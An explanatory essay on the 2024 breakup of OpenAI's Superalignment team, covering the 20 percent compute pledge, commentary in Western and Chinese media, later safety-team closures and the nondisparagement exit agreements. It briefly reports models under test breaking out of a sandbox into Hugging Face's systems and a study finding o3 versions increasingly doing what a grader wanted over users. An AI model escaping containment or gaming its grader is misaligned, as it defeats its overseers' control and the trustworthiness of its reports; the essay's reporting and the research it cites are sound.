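# What the 2024 breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team implied for joining lab safety teams

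## What happened to the Superalignment team, and did it get the computing power it was promised?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ safety teams whose stated job is to reduce the dangers of those models. Superalignment was such a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024, the same week its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly as he left that the company had let products take priority over safety. People now often cite the episode when arguing about whether those who worry about advanced AI should take safety jobs at the labs. Much of the argument is about a promise of computing power that OpenAI made when it launched the team.

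### The team and its plan

Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced the team on 5 July in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and a superintelligence would be a system much smarter than any human. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike already ran its alignment research, and most of that group moved into the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Researchers from other parts of the company joined them.

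OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement how little anyone knew about the problem. Developers aligned their models largely by having people judge the outputs and training on those judgements, which stops working once people can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it at enormous scale to work on aligning models whose outputs people couldn't judge. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems and automate the search for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Nearly every step needs compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) used to train, run and study AI models.

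The team's main published result came in a December 2023 paper on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. The team had a weak model supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some adjustment to the training, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model.

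### From the board crisis to the dissolution

By then the team had in practice lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and broke the news to Altman. Most of the staff revolted, and Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He explained his reasons in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* summarised his testimony as describing an urgent move driven by concerns about leadership.

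Sources differ on what Sutskever did between November and May. Some press reports said he co-led the team remotely, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) still described him as its co-leader when he left. But people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that he had no access to that work after Thanksgiving and no role in directing it. Their account is more specific, and they were better placed to know.

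Other people went first. William Saunders, a researcher on the team, left early in 2024. In April OpenAI fired two more of its members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information, an account of events that Aschenbrenner later disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on governance and policy and not on Superalignment, left the same month. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system that can do most economically valuable work.)

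Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. His parting statement praised the company and said he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike, the team's other leader, resigned the same day, although some reports give a later date. Kahn put his resignation on Friday 17 May, and Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, placed it a couple of days after Sutskever's. The earlier date is right because Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, quoted Leike's post, "I resigned", on the Wednesday morning and dated it to the Tuesday. Leike published his explanation on the Friday.

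Leike explained his departure in a thread on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety at the company had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his own team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and at times had been "struggling for compute". He did not mention the 20 percent pledge. He ended by telling his former colleagues that he was counting on them to change the culture from inside, which suggests he still saw reason for some people to work there.

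News of the dissolution broke the same day. OpenAI told reporters that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research and that this had begun "weeks ago". Kahn reported that the company told the roughly 25 remaining members only after Leike had left. Both accounts can be true, and if OpenAI's is accurate, the resignations did not cause the breakup and may have been partly a result of it. John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over the alignment work.

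Altman replied first, posting that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do". On the Saturday Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer signed by both men. They said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and that it should learn mainly by testing the models it was building, with "a very tight feedback loop". This was a disagreement about research, since Superalignment existed to work on systems that nobody had built yet, while Altman and Brockman were emphasizing the models OpenAI was already building. They did not answer the complaint about compute.

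### What Fortune's sources reported

Four days after the thread, Kahn published the most detailed account of that complaint. He spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation fell far short of what it had been promised. Researchers could request extra capacity, called flex compute, between budget rounds, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

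Five of the sources said that access to computing power got worse after the board crisis. They said that with Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough standing to win an argument about chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had been there from the beginning. If the majority is right, the team's supply depended on one well-placed person, and it suffered when he lost a power struggle that had little to do with the team's research. If the dissenter is right, even a cofounder who was chief scientist and sat on the board could not get the team the computing power the company had announced, and a newcomer should expect to get even less.

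It seems safe to accept that the team often asked for chips and that executives said no, though Kahn's evidence has limits. All his sources were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared losing equity under the company's exit agreements. They all knew the matter from the team's side, and Kahn printed no figure from them for how much compute the team received. But there were several of them, they agreed on the central fact while disagreeing about its history, and Leike had already said something similar under his own name. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. When OpenAI addressed the pledge ten weeks later, it argued about whom the compute was for and did not dispute the refusals.

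### What "20%" could have meant

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was loosely worded. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

Let C be the amount of work that the hardware OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do in a year. The source described three readings of the promise. It could mean 0.2C every year for four years, or 0.8C in total. It could mean 0.2C in total, spread evenly at 0.05C a year. Or it could mean 0.2C in total with most of it provided at the end, such as 0.01C in each of the first three years and 0.17C in the fourth.

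On every one of these readings the base is fixed at the level of July 2023, while the company's total compute kept growing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the total triples each year, so that it stands at C at launch, 3C a year later, then 9C, then 27C. The pledge then comes to the following shares of everything OpenAI has:

| Reading | At launch | After one year | After two years | After three years |
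|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.2C in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.2C in total, mostly in year four | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, OpenAI would have 40C of computing power. The promised share comes to 2 percent of that under the most generous reading and 0.5 percent under each of the other two.

Many people thought OpenAI had promised much more. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, introduced the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". A fifth of all OpenAI's compute every year would be 8C in the same illustration, ten times the most generous reading of the actual wording and forty times the others. A few readers pointed out at the time that a fifth of the 2023 stock would look tiny by 2027. Leike said in launch week, as AIwire reported, that "20% of compute is not a small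 amount". That was fair in July 2023, since a fifth of the existing chips would have been a great deal for one research group, but it describes only the first cell of the table well.

Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends on how the compute was to be spread over time. If the company owed the team 0.2C every year, Fortune's evidence indicates that it broke the promise, because the team had existed for ten and a half months and had received far less than that. If the compute was to be spread evenly, outsiders can't tell. Kahn's sources measured the shortfall against 20 percent, and their description would fit a team that had received 4 or 5 percent of C as well as one that had received 1 percent. If the compute was due in year four, nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI broke the promise.

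All these readings assume that OpenAI promised the compute to the team. If it did, the schedule stopped mattering on 17 May, because OpenAI could not deliver the remaining compute to a team it had dissolved, even if most of it was due later. Whether OpenAI broke its promise therefore depends on who was meant to receive the compute, and OpenAI based its defense on that point.

### What OpenAI later said the pledge covered

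On 22 July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman with twelve questions. The first was whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was really spending. (The senators, too, had dropped the words "secured to date".)

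Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered in a letter on 31 July that OpenAI would keep its promise by allocating the 20 percent to safety-related work over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). He added that the company had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across OpenAI, not just for one team. The letter gave no figure for compute spent so far. Altman posted the same position the next day, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

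TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* reported that a note attached to Altman's post objected that the allocation had been specifically for the group whose leaders had just left. The objection is partly right. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Kwon could fairly say that the text did not reserve all the compute for Superalignment.

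The original announcement reserved the computing power for a particular problem. It described the new effort as "in addition" to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. By August 2024 the pledge covered "safety efforts" of any kind, including the work that the original wording had set apart. A company can meet the broader promise largely by counting work it would have done anyway, such as filtering the outputs of a product before release.

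OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting since, under either wording. It has published one figure that could be confused with the 2023 number. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers. OpenAI introduced the system after models under test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. The added compute goes to the ongoing supervision of present models, and the match with the earlier number looks like coincidence.

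For a sense of scale, the same threefold growth would have given OpenAI about 27C by the summer of 2026. If the monitoring covered a twenty-fifth of that for one year, its overhead alone would come to slightly more than 0.2C, which is the whole pledge on its less demanding readings. By now, OpenAI could probably show without much trouble that it had met the loosest version of its promise. This would be little comfort to the people on the team in 2023 and 2024, who needed chips in a given quarter and could not plan experiments around a total that might arrive in 2027.

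### Who had left by August

Departures continued through the summer. In late August, Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 16 remained of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety. Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov were among those who had left. Schulman had also left, less than three months after he took over the alignment work. At the launch, OpenAI had named eight researchers joining Superalignment from outside the old alignment group. Thirteen months later, at least four of them (Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Burns and Burda) were no longer at the company.

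The figures of 30 and 16 come from Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April and so was not counting from a staff list, though he still had friends doing safety work there. Goldman did not publish a full list of names or a rule for who counted. Kokotajlo's 30 were people across the company concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, a different group from the 25 who were on Superalignment when it closed. His count also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record but did not give a different number.

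Kokotajlo did not claim to know why each person left. He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up", and said some former Superalignment members had found other teams at OpenAI where they could continue similar projects. He did not regret taking the job and thought he had probably done some good there, but he wished he had left sooner. He had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis.

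## What did people in the West and in China conclude about the standing of safety teams?

Some commentators thought the breakup showed that OpenAI had stopped taking the danger seriously. Others thought that the Superalignment team had lost the person who protected it, that its work would go better if spread across the company, or that it had been studying a problem too remote to matter. These explanations imply different outcomes for the safety teams OpenAI kept or set up afterwards, so they can now be compared with what happened to those teams.

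### Had OpenAI stopped worrying?

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2024), treated the resignations as what economists call a costly signal, an action that requires too much sacrifice for anyone to take it insincerely. Salib wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for a researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. It had the best models to study and a great deal of money, and an employee would be well placed to sound the alarm. He thought Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe would have given that up only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

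Salib considered two other explanations. The first was that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were presenting an ordinary downsizing as a matter of principle. Salib answered that both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. Leike had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots usable, and Sutskever was the chief scientist. The second explanation was that people inside OpenAI honestly disagreed about the risk. Salib found that hardly more reassuring. Ten months earlier the company had described its own work as a possible threat to humanity, and he didn't think it could have learned enough since then to justify closing the team while its experts were still worried.

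The claim that Leike and Sutskever had only one possible reason to leave is the weak step in the argument. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival lab, within weeks, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. People with such options give up much less by resigning, so they only have to believe that the other place is somewhat better. Sutskever also had reason enough to leave after voting to fire the chief executive, who was then reinstated.

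The compute shortage is better evidence for Salib's view, since it doesn't depend on anyone's motives for leaving. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, the team's share of compute was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" were at odds with much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

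### Had the team lost its protector?

Kahn's sources gave a narrower explanation, that only Sutskever had the standing to win an argument about chips. Kokotajlo described a similar problem across the whole company. He told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three safety-focused board members in November 2023 had "sealed the deal", and that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since then, though he admitted he couldn't see behind the scenes.

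On this account, OpenAI's general attitude to risk matters less than who takes part when executives allocate chips. A company can sincerely care about safety and still give too few chips to a team with no one to represent it in those decisions. If that is right, we would expect safety teams to do badly whenever they lose a powerful leader, whatever the merits of their research.

### Does safety work need its own team?

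OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several AI safety experts, whom he did not name, thought keeping the team separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Holmes also thought the critics had good reason for doubt, because the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. Altman also sat on the new committee advising the board on safety, along with three other directors. The four made up half the board.

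There are good reasons to spread safety staff across other teams. A researcher who sits with the people training a model can see a failure early and get the training changed, without having to ask another department for access. Separate safety teams can also leave other staff uninformed. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

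But Superalignment was poorly suited to integration because it focused on future systems. A group preparing a release needs its filters and tests to work by the launch date, and it has no immediate use for a way to supervise a superintelligence. Researchers placed in such a group can keep working on the longer-term problem only as long as their manager is willing to spare them. Integration therefore seems most promising for safety work that helps the next model, and most dangerous for work that won't be useful until several models later.

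### Was the subject too speculative?

Little was lost if that distant problem was imaginary. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* set out a theory that OpenAI had overestimated the risk of AGI, managers noticed and cut the team's resources, and the researchers felt misunderstood and left. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, was harsher. He wrote that people who gather around a "distorted view of reality" push each other towards extremes until they become toxic to the organisation that pays them.

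The Decoder also gave a good reason to doubt the theory. Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to take over Leike's role, evidently thought the subject was real. He considered AGI possible within two or three years and said OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment if it came much sooner than expected.

Still, the mood of the time helped the sceptics. In June 2024, Platformer's column *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that the safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious" when the harms from language models had been more funny than terrifying. That was a fair description until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can say that Superalignment would have prevented the attack, but part of its plan was to automate the search for bad behaviour in models, which had become a practical need by then.

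### How Chinese writers told the story

Chinese technology media covered the breakup within days, largely as a fight between factions. One unsigned article, written before Altman and Brockman's joint reply of 18 May and reposted by Coinlive, divided OpenAI into a technical faction (技术派), which wanted to apply the technology only once it was mature and controllable, and a market faction (市场派), which wanted to release it step by step and learn along the way. The two competed for the same chips, and as ChatGPT grew, it needed more computing power, which left less for safety research. The author thought that the conflict could not be repaired and that the scientists were leaving the company.

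A heading in the article described the 20 percent promise as partly 画大饼, literally "drawing a big cake", an idiom for keeping people hopeful with promises that may never be met. That is hard to reconcile with a later passage, where the author wrote that the team could get only the promised 20 percent even when working as hard as it could. The author also contrasted Altman's statements about safety with his search for chip money in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, and asked why he was in such a hurry to pile up chips if he wanted to build AI as safely as possible.

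The Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily (2024), a financial paper, drew nearly the same division on 19 May, between "conservatives" and "profit groups" in the English version. Its editor, Song Ziqiao, focused more on how Altman might have seen the choice. A fifth of the company's computing power was a huge expense and would leave OpenAI less for new products. In Song's account, Altman put present needs ahead of the team, which was an investment in the future. Song also asked whether Schulman, whose existing job was the safety of current products, would give the future much attention, and the Coinlive article raised the same doubt.

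The two-faction story explains well why a safety team and a popular product compete for hardware, but it oversimplifies motives. Altman and Brockman had defended learning from current models as a route to safety. They may be wrong, but calling them the market faction assumes that they didn't mean it. The articles also don't add independent evidence about the shortage of chips, since both drew on Leike's posts, Altman's reply and reporting by the American news site Vox. Song wrongly called Leike a cofounder of OpenAI.

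Western material often reaches Chinese readers through summaries. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, studied 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. Two of the essays came from people who had left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Aschenbrenner, formerly of Superalignment, wrote *Situational Awareness*, and Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*. Duff found that 85 percent of the pieces took no position on the essay they described. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views. Writers were more careful about politics, and only 43 percent of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Duff's sample shows that former OpenAI researchers have an audience in China, but it does not cover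 reactions to the breakup.

The most ambitious Chinese response came two years later. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, opened an essay with the two resignations and then rejected "value alignment" as a pseudo-concept. Wang saw the team's failure as more than a failure of management, arguing that alignment assumes there is a stable set of values to copy into a machine. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Wang denied that such a set exists, because liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values conflict and there is no common measure for trading them off. Wang also objected that a few American companies were choosing values on behalf of everyone, which the essay calls "ghostwriting", and that AI systems change their users' values in turn. Zilan Qian, who published an English version made with AI translation, added some doubts in footnotes.

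In the essay, Wang called much of safety teams' work "alignment theatre", after "security theatre", the term for airport checks that calm passengers without stopping terrorists. In Wang's view, the teams reassure the public and regulators, and give safety-minded employees a place in the company so that they don't leave for competitors.

This account misses much of what Superalignment was for. The team's first problem was how to get a very capable system to do what anyone intends, and that problem would remain even if all of humanity agreed on its values. Berlin's argument has little bearing on a model that breaks out of its test environment. Qian thought the criticism too harsh on researchers doing real work, though she agreed that people don't all share the same values. The charge of theatre is harder to dismiss, because a company that announces a fifth of its compute and delivers very little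 has reassured people without keeping its promise. Wang also makes the practical proposal that companies should disclose their alignment budgets and compute on the same terms as those of their product divisions.

The Chinese and English accounts share most of their facts but differ in emphasis. Both May articles called the affair 宫斗, the word for palace intrigue in costume dramas, and focused on which side had won and what it would do with the chips. Salib was more concerned with whether OpenAI had kept its commitments to the public, and with what it meant that people had chosen to leave when they could have stayed. Qian noticed that Chinese writers very commonly treat safety commitments as a matter of money, but added that people everywhere now suspect that AI companies' statements are advertising.

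### What happened to OpenAI's later safety teams

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness, a team that advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned at the same time after six years at OpenAI. According to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI gave no reason for dissolving the team. Brundage said he left because he wanted more independence and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

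His friendly farewell message, which Obsolete reproduced, urged colleagues to stay and speak up. Obsolete suggested reading such politeness with caution, because a person who believes OpenAI can still improve will not want to scare off other safety-minded people.

According to the message, the economic researchers moved under OpenAI's chief economist, other staff went to various teams, and some projects passed to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. That team lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek, who reported them in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Achiam had left by August, according to a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026). Any AGI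 Readiness project that passed to Mission Alignment had therefore lost its team twice in under two years.

A lab could also lose safety staff when it closed their team. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI when it closed its AGI Readiness team, testified about reassignment in the Musk lawsuit. Piedmont Exedra reported that members of the closed teams could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

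The case of the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, is less clear. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided its subjects among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called this "streamlining" before its stock market listing. CTech reported that Brockman said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", much the same reason OpenAI had given for breaking up Superalignment.

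OpenAI then denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for the first version of *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and concluded that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject. In both accounts, the team no longer has its own head, so the two sides may disagree mainly about whether several groups under a general head of safety still make up a Preparedness team.

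This history doesn't support the strong form of Salib's conclusion. Zico Kolter, who heads OpenAI's safety panel, testified in the Musk case that about 200 people work on safety at the company. He listed their teams, including one that works on alignment, and said that other teams had taken over some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

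Some of the research OpenAI staff publish would have suited Superalignment well. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever is grading it. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that the grader wanted one thing while users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. OpenAI's involvement in the study suggests that the company had not given up on alignment.

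The evidence better supports the idea that safety teams depend on their leaders. All four reorganisations came as the leader left the company or changed jobs. That is partly automatic, since closing a team abolishes its leader's post, and Brundage's stated reasons for leaving had nothing to do with losing a protector. But OpenAI did not appoint a new head to keep any of the four going as a separate team. The evidence for integration is mixed. Technical research on present models has evidently continued under it, but Campbell could not find a place for the work she wanted to do.

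A team's closure is good evidence that nobody at the lab still has the whole subject as their job, with a budget and a boss to defend it, but poor evidence of how much work on it continues. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much compute OpenAI gave to the same problems before and after the closure, and whether any of those people could delay a release. The disclosure Wang proposed would provide the staffing and compute figures. Kolter's figure of 200 doesn't, because it covers everything from product guardrails to alignment research and there is no earlier figure on the same basis to compare it with.

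### Whether rival labs look different

There is much less evidence about Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that spending on them appears negligible compared with the money spent making the systems more powerful. Kolter's 200 would take up most of such a plane, so the two were probably not counting the same jobs. Olson's criticism covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but a small headcount in one year doesn't show whether a lab protects its teams over time.

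Neither rival has a public history of safety-team closures like OpenAI's, but that counts only slightly in their favour. The public knows so much about OpenAI because its board tried to fire the chief executive, several researchers left angry, and a lawsuit later put insiders under oath. A quieter company could move its safety staff around just as often without outsiders hearing of it.

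## What had departing staff been prevented from saying, and what can they say now?

Much of what outsiders know about a lab's safety teams comes from people who have left, but OpenAI's former staff had been unusually quiet. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, Piper (2024) reported one reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing pay they had already earned.

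### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI gave its staff much of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value that vested (became theirs) over time. The equity agreements required staff to sign a release of claims when they left. This is normally a promise not to sue, so new employees had little reason to expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

In the leaked exit papers from OpenAI (2024), a letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep any vested equity, but the release itself became void after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative repeated the seven-day limit. Another employee who asked for two more weeks was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

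Departing employees who signed the agreement kept their vested equity. In return, they gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI and agreed not to make disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and no general exception for true statements. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except close family and professional advisers, so they could not tell anyone else why they were keeping quiet. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages and take back the equity.

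Piper reported in a second Vox article, on 22 May, that when a former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that he would not be allowed to sell it. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could normally sell only at occasional tender offers that it arranged. Someone excluded from those might never receive any money for equity worth millions of dollars. Most of the former employees gave in and signed.

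Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement, expecting to lose his vested equity, which he later estimated at about 85 percent or more of his family's net worth. This is a better example of a costly signal than the resignations Salib wrote about, since Kokotajlo gained nothing by refusing except the freedom to criticise. OpenAI later promised not to cancel the equity of people who hadn't signed, so he apparently kept his, but he couldn't have counted on that in April. He also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

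### What OpenAI's executives had signed

The day after the first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its papers, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained the founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity. Under these documents, departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The documents also let OpenAI reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman had signed the documents on 10 April 2023, and Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline.

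Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth. But it is hard to blame an overzealous personnel department when Altman himself had signed the papers that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity. His assurance that OpenAI had never used this power is not very comforting either, because the company has no need to carry out the threat if nearly every departing employee signs when threatened.

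By the time of the second report, OpenAI had gone further than Altman's first apology, saying it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee. Such a promise usually has to be negotiated, so the exception may well have covered some senior people, who would have had the most to tell.

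### What an outsider could learn from silence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of people who leave a badly run lab criticise it in public, compared with 10 percent of those who leave a well-run one. Someone leaving the badly run lab is then 0.44 times as likely to stay silent (0.4/0.9) as someone leaving the well-run one. An outsider who first thinks a lab is equally likely to be well or badly run should, after one silent departure, lower the probability that it is badly run from 50 to 31 percent.

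If a gag cuts the rates of criticism to 5 percent and 1 percent, the ratio for silence becomes 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, and the probability that the lab is bad only falls to 49 percent. Silence is then almost no evidence about the lab. Criticism is rarer but still favours "bad" by five to one, compared with six to one without the gag.

The secrecy clause made this worse, because an outsider who doesn't know about the gag will keep using 0.44. If ten people leave and each independently decides to stay quiet, that outsider will put the odds against a bad lab at more than 3,000 to one. The correct ratio is 0.96 to the tenth power, about 0.66, which still leaves a 40 percent chance that the lab is bad. In reality, departing staff talk to each other, so their silences would count for less than ten independent ones, but the outsider would still be making the same kind of mistake. Anyone who took a job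 at OpenAI before May 2024 partly because its former staff seemed content may have made it.

### Who was free to speak afterwards

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to find out which former employees were still bound by non-disparagement agreements. It estimated that over 500 might have signed one, of whom only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Some now held jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI, and the post named Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among those who might be bound. The 500 is an upper limit because the post listed people who had left, not people known to have signed, and several people replied that they never had.

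OpenAI had probably released more than five people from the ban on criticism. One former employee explained in the comments that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so they had asked permission before mentioning it. Others had received a different email, in which OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The legal force of both emails was unclear, because the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

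Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR after leaving OpenAI, said she had signed the agreement. She had since received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable, and she didn't recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. In her experience, confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person learned inside the company. She also said labs have informal power, since they can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

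If Barnes is right, OpenAI's reversal changed less than it seemed to. Former employees could now say that they distrusted the company's leaders, but often couldn't give the evidence that had convinced them. For example, a former Superalignment researcher could say that the team was short of chips, as Leike did, but the number of chips it received would normally be confidential. Outsiders would need that number to settle the argument about the 20 percent.

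Anthropic had used nondisparagement agreements too. In July 2024, cofounder Sam McCandlish said on LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since June, and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. Severance pay is new money that a person can decline, so these terms were much milder than OpenAI's. But McCandlish also acknowledged that some agreements had not made clear whether people could disclose them, so outsiders could have misread the silence of former Anthropic staff in the same way.

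Former employees have since criticised both companies openly. Fortune reported that Kokotajlo and several other former OpenAI staff went to court and to California's attorney general to oppose the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control over it. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading.

### What the law protects

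On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. Their most demanding request was that companies not punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" in its response, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but a hotline doesn't help someone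 whose concern is that the company won't listen.

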